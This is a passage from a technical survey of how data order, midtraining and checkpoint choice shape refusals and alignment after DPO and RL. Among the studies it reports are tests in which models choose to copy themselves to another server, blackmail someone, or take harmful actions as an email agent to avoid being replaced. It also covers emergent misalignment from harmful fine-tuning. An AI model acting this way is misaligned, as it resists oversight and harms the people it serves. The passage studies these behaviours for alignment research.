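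The effect also appeared in Pythia 1B, a model from another family, branched after about 50 billion tokens. DPO lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 25.3 points, from 84.3% after SFT to 59.0%, and the safety branch's by 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%. The starting points were less well matched this time, but the branch that started lower again finished higher.

In OLMo, the safety branch kept more of its refusals than the other branch, by 11.3 points on toxic requests and 13.5 points on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse, without being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also scored 0.9 points lower on four capability tests, and a classifier's ratings of the harm in the responses differed at most weakly between the branches. The protection carried over to Pythia, a second starting model, but without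 the added over-refusal, since both branches refused about 38% of the harmless requests.

### Why the effect fades in longer training runs

The branches above split off very early by current standards, since developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later OLMo checkpoints with the same 500-million-token window.

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection, in points |
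|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

The first figure is 9.1 here but 8.2 above because this series keeps the test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so its true value could easily be zero.

Lu and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the relative dose, meaning the size of the window compared with all earlier training. Their evidence is that at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, a window of 50 million tokens still has a clear effect, while one of 5 million has almost none. If they are right, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach a dose of 1%, which is more than 180 times the unique safety text they had.

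There may also have been less erosion of refusals to prevent. After DPO, the web branch of the 4-trillion-token model still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average, so it can't have lost more than 15 points, whereas the early web branch lost 32. A well-trained model may lose less of its refusal behavior whatever data it is trained on last. The tests with smaller windows don't rule this out, because they varied the dose only at the early checkpoint.

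On either explanation, a large developer probably doesn't need to worry that the last few hundred million tokens of web text will determine how well its models' refusals survive. A whole mid-training stage could matter more. Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of mid-training equal about 1.7% of its 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, a larger share than any final window in Lu and colleagues' experiment. But safety text would normally be a small part of such a stage, and the experiment tested only 1-billion-parameter models.

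### Early exposure and later forgetting

A similar hidden difference appears in skills unrelated to safety. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, post-trained them on one kind of data, and then fine-tuned them on another. In one version, the three stages used general web text, text about music, and text about chemistry, in that order, but some models were also trained on part of the music data during pretraining.

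Feng and colleagues continued post-training until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving. By then, early exposure made almost no difference to that loss. After the chemistry stage, though, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. The researchers then fixed the total amount of music data, so any text moved into pretraining was unavailable for post-training. Moving more text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry stage.

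They explain this with a simplified linear network. The two-weight model from the discussion of initialization, which predicts abx, shows the main idea. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Suppose x is a feature that only music text uses. If pretraining leaves a and b at zero, both gradients are zero, and post-training can't start using the feature. It has to fit the music data by altering features that other subjects also need, and the chemistry stage then overwrites those features. A little music text in pretraining moves a and b away from zero, so post-training can learn to use the music feature. Chemistry text doesn't use that feature, so training on it doesn't change a or b. Few weights in a real network are exactly zero, so the argument probably describes a tendency more than a strict barrier.

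Early exposure helped in Feng and colleagues' experiment, whereas safety text had to come last in Lu and colleagues'. This may be because Feng and colleagues spread the extra data through pretraining, so their models were still seeing some of it near the end. They also used the post-training data itself, while Lu and colleagues used related text in a different form. Feng and colleagues measured loss, not refusals, and didn't test preference optimization or RL as the final stage.

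### Stories about good and bad AI

Training text about AI may also affect how a model behaves as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They generated millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. They added one set or the other at different points in training, then gave every model the same SFT and DPO.

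To measure misalignment, they asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as reporting a security flaw or using it to copy themselves to another server. The table gives the share of bad choices in scenarios that the documents also covered. The post-trained models had a system prompt that described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | When the models read it | Before post-training | After post-training |
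|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | Throughout | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | Throughout | 31% | 28% |
| Good AI added | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI added | Mid-training only | 6% | 14% |
| Good AI added | Last 1 billion tokens | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AI added | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI added | Mid-training only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AI added | Last 1 billion tokens | 74% | 43% |

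Adding positive text throughout training reduced misalignment after post-training from 34% to 9%. The strongest evidence comes from the models trained on the extra documents only in the last billion tokens, because they share the baseline's pretraining and mid-training. These models differ from each other only in 500 million tokens of documents, yet after identical post-training they made bad choices 9% and 43% of the time. Those documents amount to about 0.09% of the earlier training, a proportion at which most of the protection in Lu and colleagues' experiment had disappeared. The proportion needed to have an effect therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and on how directly the text addresses it.

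The result for negative text is puzzling. Training on it throughout made the base model slightly worse than the baseline but the post-trained model better, at 21% against 34%. Training on it only near the end made the post-trained model worse than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. This could be right, but the models trained on negative text throughout also saw about ten times as much of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

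Chance variation between pretraining runs might also explain the 13-point gap. The models trained on extra documents throughout pretraining came from new runs with the data in a different order. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team trained only one per condition. Chang and colleagues found that average refusal rates can differ between runs on the same data. Nobody has measured that variation for these questions, so it's unclear whether it is large enough to explain the gap.

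The test questions were also similar to the extra documents. On questions about scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rates of bad choices after post-training were 31% for the baseline and 7% for the model trained on positive text throughout, so the effect wasn't limited to memorized cases. But these were still two-option questions about AI safety. In a separate test on base models, fictional stories about kind AIs in other settings helped much less. OLMo 2 7B, which AI2 trained without any of these documents but with far more training of other kinds, made bad choices only 8% of the time with the same system prompt, so a model can get a low rate without the positive text.

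### Narrow fine-tuning can still undo it

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the benefit lasts through more fine-tuning. Training the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code hardly changed their misalignment rates. But fine-tuning on each of three datasets of subtly harmful advice, about medicine, money and extreme sports, caused emergent misalignment in models from all four main conditions (ordinary text, filtered text, and positive or negative text throughout). No condition did consistently better than the others. A starting model that scores well on alignment tests can therefore be as vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning as one that scores badly.

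More specific midtraining may offer some protection. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on documents describing AIs that behave well except in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that put it in the special mode. When tested without that prompt, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%.

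These results did not replicate reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. O'Brien and colleagues think the method is sensitive to its training settings, so model size may not be the cause. A simpler approach, which uses the system prompt during fine-tuning to tell the model that it gives harmful advice, worked at least as well.

### The same fine-tuning data can teach different values

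*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) shows how the documents a model trains on before fine-tuning can determine what it learns from examples. The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different specification of how an AI should behave. Both specifications called for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese.

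The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. D'Amour and colleagues described this kind of underspecification. The cheese data fit both values, and the starting model determined which one the fine-tuned model learned. The experiment used four training seeds. A test on cheese alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

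Li and colleagues also tested the method in a scenario where an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent this. Training on documents about a specification and then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

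The advantage may not last with more fine-tuning data. When the researchers increased the data to as many as 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

### Do the differences survive reinforcement learning?

Developers now put their models through long RL stages, which could undo the effects of a short stage of reading. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another on the same amount of negative documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning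 questions, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The model trained on positive documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the one trained on negative documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did substantially better on these two tests than the model trained on neither set. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three averages weren't significantly different.

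OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may help by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the story behaves. This could also partly explain the puzzle in Tice and colleagues' results. But each condition was run only once, so some of the reversals on individual tests may be training noise.

Anthropic reports a more positive result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Claude should have. Before any RL, this training reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model and gave them all RL on tasks that reward harmlessness. One version had only general SFT. The other three had also been trained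 on the constitutional documents, and two of those had SFT data aimed at harmlessness or at questions about the model's values. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that were more aligned before RL stayed more aligned throughout. Kutasov and colleagues add that the documents and RL worked better together.

The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because their experiments differed. OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers, so nothing in it directly reinforced good behaviour, while Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI also used Tice and colleagues' scenarios as its documents, while Anthropic's documents described one character in detail and explained its reasons. Both companies tested for blackmail, and both found that positive documents helped.

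Kutasov and colleagues think the text a model sees before post-training matters because, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, differences between starting models should show up mostly in situations that post-training left out, and broader safety training should shrink those differences. OpenAI's agent tests don't fit this neatly, since its models had no safety training and still scored alike. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that other developers' base models may respond differently to their methods.

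## Choosing the checkpoint for preference optimization or reinforcement learning

An SFT run leaves a series of checkpoints, and researchers usually start the next stage from the one with the highest benchmark score or the lowest loss on held-out examples. Both describe the model as it is before that stage, and measures like these can miss a difference that matters later. For example, Lu and colleagues' branches refused about equally often after SFT but at different rates after DPO. Several research teams have put many checkpoints through the same next stage to see whether the best one stays ahead. In some experiments the order reversed, and in others the gap nearly closed.

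### Better SFT scores, weaker final models

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, ran SFT on Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B, varying the number and length of the training examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate. They then trained the resulting models with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The project took more than a million GPU-hours.

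For Llama, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL, so a high SFT score was only a rough guide to the final result. Repeating the same data helped the SFT score more than it helped the final model. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. In one comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than one trained on repeated data, but 5.9 points higher after RL. A little repetition still helped, since two epochs on half of the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them with the same SFT budget, both before and after RL.

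Short examples also raised SFT scores misleadingly. The model learns them quickly because they resemble what it would write anyway, but models trained on the shortest examples scored lower after RL than models trained on a random selection. In the most extreme case, Qwen3, several SFT datasets raised the score a great deal but led to worse results after RL than starting RL from the base model.

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the SFT loss function and found that model rankings after SFT could reverse after RL. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, using losses that gave more or less weight to tokens the model already assigned high probability, or that penalized it for moving away from its starting point. They then gave the models identical RL. At 1.7 billion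 parameters, the model with the best SFT score was trained with a loss that used only tokens it already assigned high probability. After RL, this model came last, behind the one trained with ordinary SFT. Perhaps the loss mainly increased the probability of outputs the model was already likely to produce.

### What to measure before RL

A checkpoint with a lower score can be a better start for RL. In an invented example, checkpoint A always solves five of ten training problems and never solves the others, so its accuracy is 50%. Checkpoint B solves each problem 30% of the time. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts at the same problem that contain both successes and failures. Checkpoint A never produces such a group, while 94% of checkpoint B's groups of eight are mixed.

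Accuracy doesn't reveal this, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, does. If c of n sampled responses to a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. Pass@64 is about 100% for checkpoint B and still 50% for checkpoint A. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each problem. A problem that a model solves in only 2 of them adds less than 1% to its accuracy on that problem, but 44% to its pass@64.

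Kang and colleagues propose pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples as predictors of accuracy after RL. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the SFT models. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| What differed in SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
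| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable across models trained on different kinds of examples, because each dataset would need its own held-out set and some sets are harder to predict than others.

These correlations are high, but each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. The final accuracy is also the best result from at least four RL runs, with several checkpoints tested in each, so a team that does only one RL run may find that the models rank differently.

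Pass@k also did less well elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k with a large k didn't always rank their SFT losses correctly, and neither did accuracy by majority vote. They don't propose another predictor. They recommend changing SFT itself, because its examples usually come from another model, while RL trains a model on its own responses. Their method, PEAR, gives each token in an example a weight. In its default form, the weight is essentially the product, over all later tokens, of

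(the trained model's probability for the token) / (the source model's probability for it)

PEAR gives tokens in a solution less weight during SFT if the trained model would almost never write what follows them. On a second set of logic puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% after PEAR and RL, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same RL. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% with PEAR and 53.3% with ordinary SFT. On mathematics, PEAR's average gain was 4 to 6 points for three of the four models tested.

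In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) suggest measuring entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems for 1 to 5.8 epochs, ran identical RL from five of the checkpoints, and repeated this with three seeds.

| SFT epochs | Accuracy before RL | Entropy before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 in a larger test after RL |
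|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 0.227 | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 0.163 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 0.156 | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 0.171 | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 0.120 | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best accuracy was the worst starting point on both measures. Pass@64 before RL would have been little help in choosing a checkpoint, since it ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%.

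Aphale and Liu attribute this to RL soon running out of mixed groups. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which exceeds one half when p is below 0.083. In one run, the 5.8-epoch model's accuracy had fallen to 2% by step 200. At that accuracy, about 85% of groups contain no correct response. Adding a KL penalty during RL didn't rescue this checkpoint, and neither did label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions.

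It's hard to say how large the reversal is, because the gap between the first and last checkpoints is 32.5 points in the scores recorded during RL but only 4.4 points in the larger test. The two tests must differ in more than the number of samples, since the 5.8-epoch model's final score is higher than its supposed peak. In the larger test, pass@10 was lower after RL than before for every Qwen checkpoint.

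Entropy isn't clearly a better predictor than accuracy here. Entropy's correlation with the peak score was 0.69 and accuracy's was −0.75, so choosing the least accurate checkpoint would have worked slightly better. Both measures probably just reflect the number of epochs. Aphale and Liu also suggest rejecting any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18, but that would have ruled out the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which did best in the larger test.

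A team can't tell from a low pass@k what a model is missing. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qu tested small models on synthetic tasks that combine several simple steps. Some checkpoints carried out every step reliably but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of SFT on combined steps, RL began to improve them. A team can therefore test the steps separately to decide whether to add examples of the steps or of how to combine them.

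A similar check works when rewards aren't binary. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a full training pipeline, uses reward@k, the average of the best reward among k responses. Before RL, its final DPO checkpoint had a higher reward@k than the model DPO started from, at every k tested. This is some evidence that DPO had made the model more reliable without removing the rarer good responses that RL could build on.

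### Choosing a checkpoint for DPO

The choice of checkpoint matters for DPO even though the preference data supply good responses, so the model doesn't have to generate them. This is because the SFT model usually serves as both the starting model and the reference. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Select Before Use* that the common practice of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often fails. They argue that SFT teaches a model to imitate good responses, while preference optimization requires it to tell better responses from worse ones.

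These goals can conflict, as in this invented example. The table gives two checkpoints' log-probabilities for a pair of responses. A value closer to zero means the response is more likely.

| | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | −40 | −38 |
| Checkpoint B | −42 | −50 |

Checkpoint A has the lower validation loss, but that loss depends only on the better response. Checkpoint A assigns the worse response about 7.4 times the probability of the better one. If DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by 5, the worse response will still be about 1.5 times as likely. Checkpoint B assigns the better response a higher probability even before DPO.

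Li and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints with RewardRank, a measure that estimates how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective and requires no training. Using it to choose the reference model for Zephyr, a popular open recipe that combines SFT and DPO, raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% compared with baselines. This win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. The 67.6% is a relative increase, so a rise from 10% to 16.8% would be a gain of about that size.

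*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) gives some reason to expect smaller differences among later checkpoints. It ran DPO from a series of SFT checkpoints and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2. Scores rose quickly for the earliest checkpoints and then levelled off, and the paper concludes that SFT had served its main purpose for DPO by step 150. However, these results come from one SFT run and one benchmark, and a different checkpoint could still be better by another measure.

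It is also unclear whether a good checkpoint helps DPO as a starting model or as a reference. *sDPO* (2024) kept the starting model fixed and changed only the reference. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on preferences worked better as a reference than the starting model did, and better than a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. *Pre-DPO* (2025) also reports gains from a separate "guiding" reference model, built without outside models or extra data. If the benefit comes mostly from the reference, a team could keep its preferred SFT checkpoint as the starting model and replace only the reference.

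### When reinforcement learning closes the gap

The strongest evidence for simply choosing the best SFT model comes from NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several SFT datasets, then trained the resulting models with a long course of RL on mathematics, in four stages that gradually allowed longer responses. Two of the SFT models differed by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before RL and by 1.6 points after it. A third model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the same base, started level with the weaker of the two and finished close to it.

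The model with the stronger start still finished ahead, but its final lead of 1.6 points might be noise. Liu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 attempts per problem. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point from evaluation noise alone, and training noise would add to this. The initial gap of 6.6 points is far too large to be noise.

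RL settings can matter more than that final gap. Starting from a single SFT model, Liu and colleagues compared three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the model's responses are during training. At the end of the second of four RL stages, the model scored 64.6% on AIME 2024 with a temperature of 0.6, 67.6% with 0.85 and 65.3% with 1.0. They recommend a temperature that keeps temperature-adjusted entropy at around 0.3. This sensitivity makes comparisons between checkpoints harder to interpret, because identical RL settings may suit one checkpoint better than another, and a checkpoint that seems bad at one temperature could do better at a different one.

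This result and Kang and colleagues' may conflict because their better SFT models had improved for different reasons. NVIDIA trained its stronger model on more data, with more responses to each problem. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral more examples, its accuracy also rose both before and after RL. Their reversals came mainly from repeated or unusually easy examples. So an improvement may last through RL if it comes from richer data, but not if it comes from repeated training on the same data. This can't be the full explanation, though, because NVIDIA trained for five or six epochs without apparent harm, and extra data didn't improve Qwen3's final accuracy in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

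### Equal accuracy, different use of tools

When RL does close the gap in accuracy, the models may still behave differently. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. The model had tools for enlarging part of an image and for running code. They prepared three starting models with SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each. Each example that used tools had one tool call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They then trained all three models with the same short RL stage, which rewarded only correct final answers.

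| Tool calls per SFT example | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Questions using a tool, before RL | Questions using a tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 47.4% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| 4 or more | 43.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The models started up to 16 points apart in accuracy and finished within 1.5 points of each other. Their tool use was fairly similar at the start but very different by the end.

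Tests without the tools help explain why accuracy converged so quickly. Before RL, the three models scored 59.7%, 62.1% and 63.5% without them. The model trained on the most tool calls scored highest, but its score was 20 points lower when it could use tools. Its low starting score with tools came from using them badly, which RL could fix simply by making tool use rare.

Hu and colleagues describe this with a simplified model of RL. Let I be the share of responses to a question that use a tool, C the accuracy of those responses, and D the accuracy of responses without a tool. During training, I changes at the rate

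I(1 − I)(C − D)

During RL, tool use grows if it leads to more correct answers than working without tools, and shrinks if it leads to fewer. If the two are equally accurate, RL doesn't push tool use in either direction, and the model keeps the tool use it learned in SFT. The first model comes close to this case. After RL, it scored 67.7% both with and without tools, and it still used them on three quarters of the questions.

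When there are several ways to earn the same reward, models trained from different checkpoints can reach similar accuracy but behave differently, because the starting model influences which way the model learns during RL. Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as refusals in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic training, can also differ.

These differences could matter once conditions change. Without tools, the model trained on two or three calls scored 70.6% after RL, about 3 points above the first model, though the two had tied when tools were available. If a developer later supplied a better tool, the third model might rarely use it.

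The SFT data still affected accuracy after RL. Hu and colleagues noticed that examples with many tool calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the single-call examples. They kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning, about a quarter of the original text, and trained on them for longer to make up for the smaller amount of text. After RL, the resulting model was more accurate on all five benchmarks than the one trained on the original data. So an apparent convergence among three starting models doesn't show that every starting model will reach the same level.

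### Random rewards and the Qwen models

RL can improve some starting models even when the reward does not identify good answers, contrary to what all the experiments above assume. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using either correct or useless rewards. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The same useless rewards usually did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

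Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write computer code to work through problems before RL. It couldn't run the code, but its answers were more accurate when it wrote it. The share of responses that reasoned in code rose from about 65% before RL to above 90% afterward, even with useless rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how much a probability may change in one update. The rewards themselves shouldn't favour any habit, since good and bad responses are equally likely to earn them. But as discussed in connection with *DAPO*, the limit holds back rare tokens much more than common ones, so random updates tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This improves the model only if its most common habit works better than the alternatives.

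Test contamination is another explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time. A Llama model of similar size could rarely do this. Qwen couldn't do it on a benchmark published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since random updates could strengthen a memorized answer just as they strengthen a habit of writing code.

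Besides contamination, unequal test conditions can overstate the benefit of RL. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran tests of widely cited models and found that several reported gains shrank substantially or disappeared when the models had the same number of attempts, prompts and version of the test. They still conclude that RL works on tasks with checkable answers.

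### Testing a method on more than one model family

Other experiments also gave different results with different model families. When Aphale and Liu repeated their programming experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with the same recipe, longer SFT did no harm. Starting models with 35% to 41% accuracy finished with pass@10 between 84% and 88%, and their ranking did not change. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, more SFT examples improved Mistral's final accuracy but not Qwen3's.

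Comparisons like these rarely isolate the effect of model family. DeepSeek-Coder is more than twice the size of the Qwen model. Its starting accuracy was at least twice as high, and well above the level at which most groups contain no success. Qwen and DeepSeek models of similar size and starting accuracy might have behaved alike.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) applies the same RL recipe to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the Qwen models are base models and the Llama model is instruction-tuned. If the Llama model gained less, this might be because it had already learned from earlier post-training what the Qwen models were still learning from RL. A cleaner comparison would use a base model from each family.

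The results for Qwen3-4B show why a second family is useful. Training on 5,000 math problems with checked answers raised its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model with no access to correct answers, raised it to 79.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give higher scores to good reasoning. Better formatting can't explain much of the gain, because only 1.8% of the original model's answers were correct but badly formatted.

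Given the findings of *Spurious Rewards*, it is also possible that almost any RL would have brought out mathematical skill that this model already had. The main comparison can't rule this out, because none of its eight combinations of prompts and rewards used random rewards. The results for conversation are easier to attribute to the reward, because the gain depended heavily on the choice of training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after RL on mathematics with checked answers, and to 61.2% after RL on chat prompts with the reward model.

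Suppose a team finds that a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points. Random rewards have raised that model's score by slightly more, so the result is no evidence that the new reward contains useful information. A 5-point gain on a Llama model would be better evidence for the method if random rewards didn't produce the same gain.

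## Fine-tuning models that have already been aligned

Many teams fine-tune a chat model that someone else has already aligned. They inherit its refusals, its base model, and whatever traces earlier training stages left in the weights. Testing the chat model may not reveal how any of these will respond to more training. One theory predicts that further training tends to move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Researchers have also repeated one emergent misalignment experiment on enough different models to show how much the result varies.

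### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this pull "elasticity" and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more deeply it was aligned.

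Ji and colleagues' explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing data. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to store that text in −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes 1. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better. They assume that a model of limited size can capture only some of the patterns in its data, so it saves the most bits overall by fitting the larger dataset.

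Suppose a model's pretraining data are k times as large as its alignment data. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 200 million of alignment, for example, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues prove that if the aligned model is then fine-tuned on a third, much smaller dataset, its compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data as the third dataset grows. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

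The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats all three datasets as one pool, but developers train on them in sequence, which gives the latest data far more influence than their size suggests. If a model weighted its data by size, the alignment data would hardly have changed its behaviour, unless very little of the pretraining text resembled a chat. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason why alignment might be easy to overwrite than as an estimate of how quickly this happens.

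If elasticity is real, two chat models with the same refusal rate but different base models should become less alike during further training, because each would drift back towards its own base model. Ji and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three equal parts, saving a checkpoint after each. They trained the first checkpoint on responses generated by the second (forward alignment), trained the second on responses generated by the first (inverse alignment), and compared the training losses. They did the same for the other two pairs of checkpoints. Across three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and three datasets, the loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

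The pattern is consistent, but the two directions use different training text. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable that text is. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable responses, inverse alignment would have a lower loss even if models had no tendency to revert towards their pretrained state.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either safe answers or favourable film reviews. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 opposite examples. Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster, and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to resistance once a model is close to its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on more tokens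 (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion).

A safer model has more safety to lose, so a faster decline alone is weak evidence of elasticity. The fact that the models with more positive training ended up less safe is stronger evidence. But unsafe examples would make a model less safe even without a pull towards pretraining, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of elasticity. It also used only small models and small fine-tuning datasets, with no preference optimization or RL. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment, and they leave open how it scales with model size. The results don't show that a large chat model aligned on millions of examples would revert in the same way.

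Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for the same behaviour. In the simplest version of their theory, let s be the share of a model's responses that are safe, aᵢ the probability of each possible next token among safe responses, and bⱼ the same for unsafe ones. The force pushing the model back is

−s × (sum of aᵢ²) + (1 − s) × (sum of bⱼ²)

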